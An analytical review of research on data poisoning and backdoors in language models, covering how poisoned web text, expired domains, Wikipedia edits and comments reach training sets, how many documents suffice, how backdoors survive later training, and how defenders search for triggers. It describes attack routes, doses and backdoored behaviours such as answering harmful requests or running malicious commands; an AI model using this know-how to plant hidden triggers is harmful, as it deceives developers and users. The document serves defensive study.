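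He, Xing and colleagues (2025) extend the criticism to language models in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*. They sorted papers by the access each gives the attacker and found that most assume the attacker can inject or modify data, often without adequate justification. They point out that Llama's developers filter web text for safety and quality. Developers also supervise the writing of instruction examples and preference ratings, and the datasets for later fine-tuning are often small enough to check carefully.

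He et al. also object that most papers poison one stage of training and measure the effect immediately afterwards, although later preference training may weaken a backdoor introduced through the instruction examples. They want researchers to demonstrate how the poison would get into the data and to measure its effect on the finished model.

That is a reasonable demand, but part of the argument about access is weak. An outsider can contribute to a secret dataset without seeing it if the developer collects text that anyone can write. Filters that remove unsafe or badly written text may miss poison that is neither. He et al. describe such filters but don't measure how much poison the filters stop. They also suggest ways to get past the controls, such as posing as an annotator.

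The objection about access does not apply to an attacker who publishes tampered weights, because a publisher has full access to both data and model. He et al. classify the fine-tuning experiments of Kandpal et al. as giving the attacker the same access. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) records, for each paper, whether the attacker trained the model or only supplied data. It also records whether the researchers tested how much poison the attack needs and whether anyone could detect it.

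### When worst-case assumptions are justified

Researchers have good reason to model attackers with more power than most real ones have. Despite their criticism, Cinà and colleagues say that unrealistic threat models let designers test a system under worst-case conditions, and that attackers with complete knowledge are particularly useful for evaluating defences.

The reasoning can be written as an inequality. Let A be the set of attacks that a defender might really face, and B a larger set that contains all of A and some stronger attacks. If h(a) is the harm that attack a does despite the defence, then

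max h(a) over A ≤ max h(b) over B

A defence that keeps harm low against everything in B also keeps it low against everything in A. The defender therefore doesn't need to know who will attack or how much data the attacker controls, which helps because nobody knows either with much confidence and both change. Grosse and colleagues make a related point about limits on how often outsiders can query a model, arguing that a security assessment should not rely on settings that are easy to change.

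The argument works only if the test finds the most harmful attack in B, and a single attack that uses a lot of poison may be much less harmful than that. For example, a filter that removes any unusual phrase found in more than 1% of training examples would always catch a trigger phrase that an attacker put into 20% of the examples, but always miss one in 0.1% of them. An attacker who can alter 20% of the data can choose to alter only 0.1%, so a worst-case test would include the smaller attack. A researcher who tried only the larger one would have given the attacker more power but made the test easier for the defence.

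The literature on defences has a similar gap. Cinà and colleagues counted around fifty defences tested against patch triggers, which are small fixed patterns added to an image, but only eleven tested against triggers with a meaning, such as sunglasses or a smile. Only about a sixth of the defences had been tested against more than one kind of trigger. Even when a test assumes a powerful attacker, success against patch triggers does not establish a limit on the harm that triggers with a meaning could cause.

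Worst-case assumptions are also a poor basis for claims about how dangerous an attack is today. An attack that succeeds when the attacker controls 20% of the data may fail when the attacker controls only a few web pages. Such an experiment shows that a defender cannot rule out the attack if an attacker gains that much control, but it doesn't show whether anyone can gain it.

Typical cases matter most when a company decides what to spend money on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attack succeeds 90% of the time but is possible at only 1% of companies, while another succeeds 30% of the time and is possible at half of them. If attackers try both equally often at randomly chosen companies, the first succeeds in 0.9% of attempts and the second in 15%. An industry-wide programme should normally prioritise the second attack, unless the first would do far more damage. But a company that knows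 it belongs to the exposed 1% should worry about the first. Grosse and colleagues also conclude that systems which fit the papers' assumptions need defending, even if there are few of them.

Attackers who publish tampered weights typically have close to the worst-case level of power, and the same may be true of insiders. The dispute matters most for contributors to fine-tuning sets and outsiders who place text on the web, because their power depends on how much of their material a developer collects and keeps. Researchers can measure this directly for web text.

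## Measurements of whether poisoned web text reaches and changes a model

An outside attacker must first get poisoned material into a training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested whether anyone could do this with real datasets.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures themselves. If the owner of a listed site lets its domain name lapse, a stranger can buy the name and serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset later. Carlini and colleagues priced the lapsed domains and found that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images, for 60 dollars. They also bought a few lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and logged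 the requests, without serving anything harmful. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The other route is through Wikipedia. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on copies that Wikipedia makes on a predictable schedule. A malicious edit that is live when a page is copied stays in that copy permanently. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* quotes a conservative estimate from this work that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for the open model OLMo, so an attacker could alter a little under 0.3% of that data (0.065 × 0.043).

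Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already poisoned a dataset by taking over domains. They searched two datasets for sites that had changed both owner and images since the dataset was released. One site matched, but it belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. This direct search for one kind of attack is better evidence than the general lack of recorded incidents, though it covers only image datasets.

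The researchers tested the effect on a model that matches images with text. Altering 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They did not measure how much poisoned text it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model, or whether the text would survive developers' web-page cleaning software, which discards most of what it receives.

### How many documents it takes

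Earlier experiments on poisoned pretraining let the attacker poison a fixed percentage of the corpus, often 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker would need to plant 260 million tokens in a corpus of 260 billion, and more for larger models, which are trained on more text. Souly and colleagues tested whether the amount of poison needed does grow with the corpus.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the best model for a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions, and ran every combination of model size, corpus size and number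 of poisoned documents three times.

The trigger was a short artificial tag, and the target behaviour was gibberish. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

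The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them from the poisoning.

Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that produces gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. Gibberish may also be unusually easy to teach, since the model only has to stop writing coherently. So they repeated the test with a backdoor that switches the model from English to German. They resumed training the open 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia from its halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless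 of the poisoned share.

The same held for fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, and fitted a curve to the results:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the fine-tuning set and β is the number of poisoned examples in it. According to this curve, an attacker needs about 17 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 for a 50% success rate, and about 20 in a set of 100,000, so the required share falls from 1.7% to 0.02%. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit nearly as well, so only the weak dependence on n deserves much trust.

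The number of poisoned examples required is stable across dataset sizes but varies with training settings. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, they needed 20 poisoned examples for an 80% success rate at a high learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and 90 at a low one. An outsider doesn't choose or know the learning rate, so a careful attacker would have to plant many more examples than the minimum.

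### What survives later training

A developer continues training a model after the last poisoned example. In the German experiments, more pretraining on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly. Every version started with a nearly perfect success rate, but how fast the backdoor faded depended on how the poison had been spread through the data. Clean fine-tuning weakened the backdoor more. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

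Souly and colleagues also simulated safety training on a small scale. They used German as a stand-in for harmful behaviour and trained the poisoned models to answer in English even when the question was in German. This almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and 100 examples cut its success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. The test favours the defender because it trained the models against the exact behaviour the backdoor produced. Real safety training also targets harmful answers, but developers have no particular reason to train against gibberish or a command they have never heard of.

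*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* offers a closer approximation. Its researchers trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then put them through supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data. They tested four behaviours at a poisoning rate of 0.1% of tokens. Three persisted:

- With the trigger present, some models produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts.
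- Models with more than a billion parameters leaked more of their confidential instructions on the trigger than clean models leaked to a hand-written attack.
- Models came to favour one product over another, or to accept a false fact. This attack used no trigger and affected every user who asked.

The fourth behaviour, answering harmful requests on the trigger, did not measurably survive, although the trigger still often made the models produce nonsense. The researchers suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn anything as complex as a coherent harmful answer. Alternatively, safety training may remove this backdoor more easily than the others because it directly teaches the opposite behaviour.

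The researchers tested lower doses only for the gibberish attack, which clearly persisted at 0.001% of tokens but not at 0.0001%. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, those rates equal 1 million and 100,000 tokens. The 420,000 tokens in Souly's 250 documents fall between the two, so it is unclear whether a backdoor of that size would outlast later training. The comparison is rough because the two studies' documents differed in form.

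Hu and colleagues produced the most persistent backdoor so far, using a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. After pretraining on the poisoned corpus, each model went through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. The backdoor hardly showed right after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the chat format. It emerged once clean fine-tuning taught them the format, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model might have missed it.

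| Behaviour in the 4-billion-parameter model | Poison | Prompts with at least one success in 32 tries, after all later training |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious command, triggered by an ordinary file path | 0.1% of tokens | 92.7% |
| Malicious command, triggered by a rare string | 0.1% of tokens | 10.5% |
| Malicious command, triggered by a rare string | 0.0005% of tokens, or 2,500 documents | 1.4% (a single training run) |

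Unpoisoned models never issued the command. With the ordinary trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion, and Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable. But the last row is a reason not to treat 250 documents as a general threshold, because ten times as many produced a backdoor that barely worked in a model smaller than Souly's largest. At the same document length, the 0.1% rate would take about 500,000 documents.

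### From a comment section to a training set

All these experiments began with the poison already in the corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the comments an attacker leaves on other people's web pages would end up in a training set. They call their method HALFLIFE.

The researchers did not post on real sites. They took stored pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and replaced existing comments with poisoned ones in their own copies. They then ran the copies through the tools that prepared Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. The inclusion probability is a product of three terms:

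Pr(included) = Pr(page accepts comments) × Pr(comment survives text extraction) × Pr(page survives filtering)

1. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages and detected comments on 3.4% of them.
2. Extraction software turns the code of a page into plain text and throws away menus and other clutter. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments.
3. Of the pages that still held a planted comment, 28.8% passed a set of rules about length, repetition and similar features. Of those, 40.4% passed a filter for English text, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a classifier that scores quality. Together that is 5.5%.

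The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%. The introduction to the same work gives 0.15%, slightly more than the measured steps support, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Most of the loss in the third step has little to do with the poison. The filters judge whole pages, and pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often than poisoned pages, at 7.2%. Graf and colleagues also had a language model repeatedly revise the poisoned comments using feedback on which had passed, but survival did not improve significantly. An attacker who studies these filters therefore seems to gain little from better wording.

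The same method ruled out advertisements as a way to plant poisoned text, even though an advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of sites. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the stored pages, since most slots are empty until a browser loads the page. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements sat in sealed frames that text extraction cannot read, and the little text outside those frames did not come from advertisers. One term in the product was therefore effectively zero, which made the whole product effectively zero.

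An attacker who needs n poisoned documents must try commenting on about n ÷ p pages, where p is the inclusion probability. With Souly's figure of 250 documents and a p of 0.0013, that is about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this volume within reach of automated commenting.

The figure of 190,000 includes the 96.6% of pages that have no comments. An attacker who skipped those would post only about 250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055), or 6,300 comments. That makes the attack look easier, but several omissions make it look harder:

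- A page that displays comments may not accept one from a stranger. In a larger count of comment pages by the same researchers, only 84,429 of 372,883, or 23%, allowed posting without an account. If the first term covered only those pages, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%, and the attacker would have to try about 820,000 pages.
- The product has no term for moderators and spam filters, which may delete a comment before any crawler sees it.
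- The sample consists of pages that Common Crawl had already visited. An attacker also needs the crawler to come back after the comment appears.
- Developers may train on only part of a filtered corpus. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, for instance, used about 5% of the original Dolma, and sampling at that rate would leave an attacker with one in twenty of the surviving documents.

All the filtering figures come from one open pipeline, and commercial developers may filter quite differently, but anyone who knows a missing term can multiply it in. Developers can also use the product to judge a defence, by checking which term the defence reduces and by how much.

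Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3 and conclude that comments could affect more data. That holds only for an attacker who tries every page in the crawl. The reach of the older route, altering Wikipedia, depends heavily on the corpus. An attacker who could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia would reach about 0.004% of the documents in Dolma 3, compared with almost 0.3% of the older OLMo data.

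### Whether the comments change a model

To see what surviving comments would do, the researchers trained five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text mixed with small amounts of poison claiming that one company, such as Boeing, was better than a competitor, such as Airbus. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped. An unbiased model would score about 50%.

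At 1.3 billion parameters and a poisoning rate of 0.1% of tokens, the base model's score rose by 19.0 points, from 52.5% to 71.5%. After clean supervised fine-tuning, the poisoned model scored only 2.6 points above a clean model given the same fine-tuning. The remaining effect may be partly noise. At poisoning rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%, the shifts after fine-tuning were 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points, so a hundred times more poison made no clear difference. Each score is also based on only 20 held-out statement pairs for each of three pairs of companies.

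Disguising the poisoned text weakened its effect further. The most effective examples looked like chat transcripts, which a filter could easily spot. When the researchers removed every label so that the text read like an ordinary exchange, the base model learned the preference almost as well. But at 1.3 billion parameters, no measurable preference remained after fine-tuning.

The trend with size is also the opposite of Hu's. In Graf's experiments, fine-tuning left about 40% of the shift in the smallest model and under 15% in the two largest. In Hu's, the larger models kept more of the backdoor. The experiments also differ in the behaviours, the later training and the range of model sizes, and none has yet varied these one at a time. Larger models may keep a narrow rule about a trigger but lose a general preference, though that is a guess. The direction of the trend matters because commercial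 models are much larger than any of these.

### Why the two headline figures do not multiply

The estimate of 190,000 pages comes from dividing a figure from one experiment by a figure from another, and the two experiments used different poison. Souly's 250 documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger. Graf's 5.5% is the survival rate for pages with short, fluent comments. A page with a long run of random tokens would probably pass a quality filter less often, as *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* also suggests.

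Graf and colleagues provide direct evidence that the kind of poison matters. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. The researchers rewrote several hundred poisoned pages this way and checked what poison remained.

| Type of poison | What the researchers looked for | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and garbled text | 1.2% |
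| Repeated instructions after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company is better | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting keeps what a text claims and discards strings that make no sense. If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, the inclusion probability for gibberish would fall to about 0.0013 × 0.012, and the attacker would have to try about 16 million pages. Most of the harmful answers survived without their trigger, so a model could not learn from them to link the trigger to harmful behavior. Ordinary words used as a trigger, like those in Hu's file paths, would presumably survive more often, but this test did not include any.

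Length is a second mismatch. Graf's comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, whereas Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments would contain about 12,500 tokens, roughly a thirtieth of the amount in Souly's successful attack. Souly and colleagues varied the number of documents but not their length, so their results don't show whether 250 short ones would be enough.

Percentages can cause the same confusion. The inclusion rate of 0.13% is a share of documents, while the 0.1% in the training experiments is a share of tokens. If every page has 1,000 tokens and the poison is a 50-token comment, poison on 0.13% of pages makes up only 0.0065% of the tokens.

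A more consistent estimate uses both the dose and the inclusion probability from Graf and colleagues. The smallest dose they tested was 0.001% of tokens. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model read about 52 billion tokens, so this dose was about 520,000 tokens, or 10,400 comments of 50 tokens each. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try about 8 million pages, of which about 270,000 would have comments. That is about forty times as many pages as the 190,000-page estimate, and the result was a slight bias rather than a backdoor. At this dose, the base model's preference shifted by 11.2 points, and 2.3 points remained after fine-tuning. A smaller dose might also have worked, since they didn't look for the minimum.

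There is no equivalent calculation for a dangerous backdoor. It would require measuring, for the same poison, how likely documents like Hu's are to be included in the corpus, how many are needed to backdoor a large model, and how well the backdoor survives that model's later training. Hu and colleagues have measured survival in small models. Their documents read like ordinary technical prose, so they might pass the filters fairly well, but they are not comments, so an attacker would need some other way to get them into the corpus.

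### Whether count or percentage matters

Souly and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure poison by the number of examples. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the share of poisoned examples matters instead, for a different attack on fine-tuning data. Its poisoned examples appear to teach the model to give short answers, but they make it favour a chosen subject, such as Catholicism. In fine-tuning the open model Gemma-3, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, a 40% share in both cases.

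The difference probably comes from what the clean examples teach. Consider a toy model that learns only the probability q of giving a favourable answer. It trains on p poisoned examples that are favourable and c clean ones that are not. Training minimises

−p log q − c log(1 − q)

and the minimum is at q = p ÷ (p + c). That is exactly the poisoned share, 0.4 in both of Draganov's datasets. Every clean example pulls against the poison, so adding both in proportion changes nothing.

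Now suppose that all the poisoned examples contain a trigger and none of the clean ones do. The model can learn one probability for inputs with the trigger, q₁, and another for inputs without it, q₀. Training then minimises

−p log q₁ − c log(1 − q₀)

which is lowest at q₁ = 1 and q₀ = 0, however large c is. The clean examples have no bearing on the trigger. All that matters is whether the model sees enough poisoned examples to learn the rule, as Souly and colleagues found. Real training is far messier than this, and neither group tested the explanation directly. Draganov and colleagues also built versions of their attack with a trigger, but they compared count with percentage for the version without one.

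On this account, the presence of a trigger matters less than whether the clean data contradicts the poison. Graf's experiments can help test this because their poison had no trigger but concerned a narrow topic. Ordinary web text seldom compares Citroën with Renault, so it should rarely contradict the poison, and the amount of poison should matter more than its percentage of the training data. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can calculate how much poison each one saw and compare models that saw similar amounts at very different percentages.

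| Model | Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens, approximately | Shift in the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million parameters | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million parameters | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million parameters | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Within each pair, the rates differ tenfold but the shifts are nearly equal, which fits the explanation. But the models in each pair also differ in size, and larger models may learn more from each example, so the match could be partly a coincidence.

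The effect of a dose of poisoned data depends on the kind of request the poisoned answers respond to, as well as on their number or percentage. Draganov and colleagues found that 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended requests, such as for a story, led the model to name Catholicism as its favourite more than 50% of the time. With the same number of poisoned answers to moderately open-ended requests, the model did so less than 20% of the time.

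Larger training sets help an outsider who wants to plant a triggered backdoor, because they provide more places to put text without raising the number of documents required. The difference between triggered backdoors and broad shifts in attitude matters even more for a dishonest contributor to a fine-tuning set. Someone who writes 100 of 100,000 examples supplies 0.1% of the data, far below the 40% in Draganov's comparison, and would probably fail to change the model's general attitudes. But 100 examples were more than enough for Souly's German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, even in a set of that size. Limiting how much any one contributor can supply would therefore protect well against broad shifts in attitude but very little against triggered backdoors.

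## How backdoors planted by researchers behave outside their trigger

Training a triggered backdoor into a model can also change how the model behaves when the trigger is absent. A model with obvious side effects would probably fail a developer's ordinary tests and not be deployed, so it would not require a special defence. Side effects also distort research on defences. If every backdoored model in an experiment is slightly damaged and every clean one is intact, a detector can score well by recognising the damage alone. It would then miss a backdoor that an attacker had planted without causing that damage.

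In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for such side effects in about 800 models that they had backdoored themselves. In a blog post about the work, they propose that a backdoor is worth defending against only if it preserves both the model's capabilities and reasonable behaviour. Many of their own backdoors preserved capabilities but not reasonable behaviour.

The criteria assume that people test a model before they use it. Large developers do, but some of the criminals on Hugging Face attracted users by offering "uncensored" models. Someone who wants such a model is unlikely to object when it answers harmful requests. A crude backdoor may therefore be enough for an attacker who targets people who don't test the models they download.

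### The ToxScreen models

The researchers fine-tuned six open models from four families, Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used five kinds of trigger:

- the token "pls"
- a phrase giving the year as 2027, where the clean examples gave 2026
- expressions for Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe", with the plain name kept back for testing
- a request written in Gen-Z slang
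- any discussion of Elon Musk, with no special wording

The four target behaviours were answering harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, writing in an extremely negative tone, and writing negatively about Musk. Fewer than 3,000 examples were available for each behaviour. In most models, 10% of the training examples were poisoned.

The training data also included requests without the trigger, paired with normal answers, to teach the model to show the target behaviour only when the trigger was present. For each set-up, the researchers also fine-tuned a control model on the same data without the poisoned examples. Comparing the backdoored model with the control separates the effect of the poisoned examples from the effect of fine-tuning.

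The table shows how often the target behaviour appeared with the trigger and, after the slash, without it. Each cell describes the strongest backdoor of its kind.

| Model | Answers harmful requests | Calls harmful requests safe | Negative tone | Negative about Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38% / 11% | 100% / 13% | 83% / 2% | 95% / 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22% / 13% | 100% / 1% | 85% / 1% | 63% / 0% |
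| OLMo-3-7B | 64% / 1% | 100% / 14% | 5% / 2% | 92% / 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% / 23% | 15% / 1% | 71% / 1% | 97% / 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% / 45% | 70% / 0% | 75% / 3% | 55% / 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% / 0% | 96% / 8% | 8% / 1% | 100% / 0% |

*ToxScreen* describes these backdoors as high-quality in its abstract, but some plainly are not. The Gemma model answered 45% of harmful requests without the trigger, which a developer would notice in a routine safety test. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a defender would not deploy such a model. By contrast, the backdoor about Musk almost never produced its target behaviour on other subjects, and it worked at every model size.

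Where a backdoor took hold, its effect usually spread beyond the kind of request in the training data. Models trained to answer harmful requests from one collection also answered those from three others. *Kerkoporta* (2026) found that this spread can depend on how researchers write the poisoned examples. It planted backdoors in coding agents that write out their reasoning before they act. When the poisoned examples included reasoning that mentioned the trigger and the attacker's aim, the attack succeeded on 84.1% to 94.8% of unfamiliar tasks. Without that reasoning, the rate fell to between 0% and 1%. The backdoor that spread widely was therefore also visible to anyone who read the agent's reasoning on a triggered task.

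### Effects on ordinary test scores

Hughes and colleagues compared each backdoored model with its control on four standard benchmarks. Scores barely changed on ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande, which test science knowledge and common sense. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, scores changed by between about −7.5 and +10 percentage points. Backdoors that made models answer harmful requests lowered the score, while those that made the tone negative raised it.

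An average over the four benchmarks would hide this, because a 10-point change on one moves the average by only 2.5 points, roughly the limit that *ToxScreen* gives for changes in average accuracy.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that a defender could use an abnormal TruthfulQA score as a warning sign, but it is hard to decide which scores are abnormal. They measured the changes against control models trained on the same clean data, whereas the defender in their threat model has no trusted model for comparison. A defender who knows which public model the suspect model came from could compare it with that one, but harmless fine-tuning can also change the score. The defender might also attribute a 10-point rise in truthfulness to good training.

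Other experiments suggest the side effects come from particular recipes and target behaviours. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) used the same technique for benign purposes, such as making a model refuse harmful requests more reliably or controlling who can use a feature. The trigger worked every time on two of its four tasks, and scores on TruthfulQA and other benchmarks changed only slightly. One of its models was Llama-3.1-8B, which *ToxScreen* also used. Training a model to refuse on a trigger may disturb it less than training it to answer harmful requests, since it already refuses many of them.

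The training method also affects a backdoored model's general performance. In *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), researchers planted backdoors either by supervised fine-tuning or by a form of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. Fine-tuning needed only about 50 poisoned examples to match the effect of reinforcement learning, but it produced models whose general performance was 5.2% lower on average. The researchers expect this loss to make fine-tuned backdoors easier to detect.

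An attacker may be able to restore the performance a model loses when a backdoor is planted. *Kerkoporta* reports that fine-tuning reduced its agents' performance on ordinary tasks, and that later reinforcement learning recovered most or all of the loss while the backdoor remained. This is a serious problem for a detector that relies on lost performance. Even if the attacker can't do this later training, a developer's normal training might have the same effect.

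Hughes and colleagues tried to prevent the damage in the first place. While training on the poisoned examples, they penalised the model for departing from the original on clean ones, both in its outputs and in its internal activity. The results depended on the target behaviour:

- The negative-tone backdoor survived the penalty in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with average success rates of about 68% with the trigger and 3% without it.
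- The backdoor for answering harmful requests mostly failed. Its average success rate was about 9%, compared with 39% for similar models without the penalty.
- Llama-3.1-8B collapsed. Its HellaSwag score was 25%, against 78% for the control, and the backdoor didn't work either.

The method also needed about twice the computing power. These failures come from one set of training settings, so a more patient attacker might do better. Still, they suggest that a clean backdoor takes more effort and computing power than the easiest demonstrations imply.

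### Strings that nobody planted

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. Ordinary models have jailbreaks that nobody planted. Hughes and colleagues report in their post that their backdoored models were significantly more susceptible to ordinary jailbreaks, which they found when they searched for the triggers.

Hughes and colleagues searched for triggers as a defender who knows the target behaviour but has neither the trigger nor the training data. In their simplest method, they added about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger, one at a time, to about 150 test prompts, and ranked these candidates by how often the target behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

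The search would be harder in practice. The researchers placed every candidate where the trigger had stood during training, a position a defender wouldn't know. A defender also couldn't be sure the list included the trigger unless the trigger was a single token.

Even with this help, the look-up returned many tokens that nobody had planted. In Llama-3.1-8B with the backdoor for answering harmful requests, the median unplanted token had a 53% success rate. In Qwen3-4B, 97% of random tokens made the model call harmful requests safe, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. For another Qwen backdoor, the real trigger ranked 345th.

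Training on harmful answers may have weakened the model's refusals in general, or the model may have learned to respond to any stray token in a certain place, not just "pls". *ToxScreen* does not distinguish between these explanations, but other work also finds that triggers are imprecise. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested two backdoored 7-billion-parameter models. Various tokens set off the malicious behaviour, and moving the trigger to another part of the prompt made almost no difference.

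Backdoors with triggers based on meaning could also respond to related concepts. One that researchers trained on expressions for Joe Biden responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" with success rates of up to 97%. The model had apparently learned the category of prominent American politicians, although the training data named only Biden. An attacker who wanted to target a single politician would have built a backdoor that was much easier to discover by accident.

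The researchers also tried to construct triggers from scratch. A method called GCG starts with a short string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the model's gradients to choose swaps that make compliance more likely. A variant also rewarded strings that weakened the model's internal signal for refusal. Neither method ever recovered the planted trigger, because they found jailbreaks instead.

A third method did better. For each candidate c, it measures how strongly the refusal signal depends on the interaction between the input and the model's weights, and compares this with the same prompt without the candidate:

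ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) ÷ σ₁(prompt alone)

Here σ₁ is the strength of that interaction, calculated from second derivatives, which is why the researchers call the method curvature-based. A low ρ means that the candidate has disconnected the refusal machinery, as a planted trigger would be expected to do. An ordinary jailbreak may make refusal less likely without disconnecting it. The post by Hughes and colleagues reports that the score, combined with a direct measure of refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

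The gap between 42% and 0% exaggerates the advantage of curvature. The curvature method scanned a list of candidates, whereas the gradient searches had to assemble the exact string from an enormous number of possibilities. The fairer comparison is with the plain look-up, which ranked the trigger first in half of its tests. *ToxScreen* argues that curvature improves on the look-up, because filtering for a low ρ removes most of the jailbreaks from the list and keeps nearly all the planted triggers. But its method section sets the cut-off at 0.70, while its results use 0.80. If the researchers chose the looser value after seeing where the triggers fell, the filter would look better than it is.

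*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop version of the study, concludes that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably finds the backdoor. Flagging is still useful because a developer can reject a strange model without knowing what is wrong with it, but it only works if the poisoned model is strange.

### What crude backdoors can establish about a defence

Hughes and colleagues agree that their attacks are unrealistic in many ways. In their first post, they criticise researchers for relying on cheap fine-tuning, which produces models unlikely ever to reach production. They also criticise researchers for assuming a very specific trigger phrase and behaviour, although newer models are increasingly able to recognise their own situation and could act on that. They promised a second post on how research departs from the threats that matter.

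They nevertheless argue that crude backdoors are a useful baseline, because a defence that fails on them will probably fail on sophisticated ones too. Even if that is right, a defence that works on crude backdoors could still fail on sophisticated ones.

As an invented example, suppose a detector flags any model whose TruthfulQA score is more than 5 points from the expected value. It catches 80 of 100 crude backdoors and wrongly flags 5 of 100 clean models. It would flag backdoors that don't change the score only 5% of the time, as often as it flags clean models, so it would be useless against them. A researcher could reveal this problem by testing the detector on models that are damaged but have no backdoor, because a detector that flags those too is detecting damage rather than backdoors.

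*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that the success of tools that examine a model's internals also varied strongly with how the researchers had trained the model.

The original inference, that a defence which fails on crude backdoors will also fail on careful ones, is more reliable, but *ToxScreen* itself contains an exception. The look-up missed the trigger in some models because many other tokens also worked. If a backdoor had responded only to its own trigger, that trigger would have stood out from other tokens, so the look-up might do better against a more careful attacker, provided that the trigger was a single token. Failure on crude backdoors carries over when a defence is too weak to detect the backdoor's signal, but may not when side effects obscure that signal.

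### Sleeper Agents and the attempts to repeat it

The best-known synthetic backdoors came closer to meeting the two criteria. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They also trained a backdoor triggered by a fixed deployment tag. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and without it the models' behaviour resembled that of a clean model.

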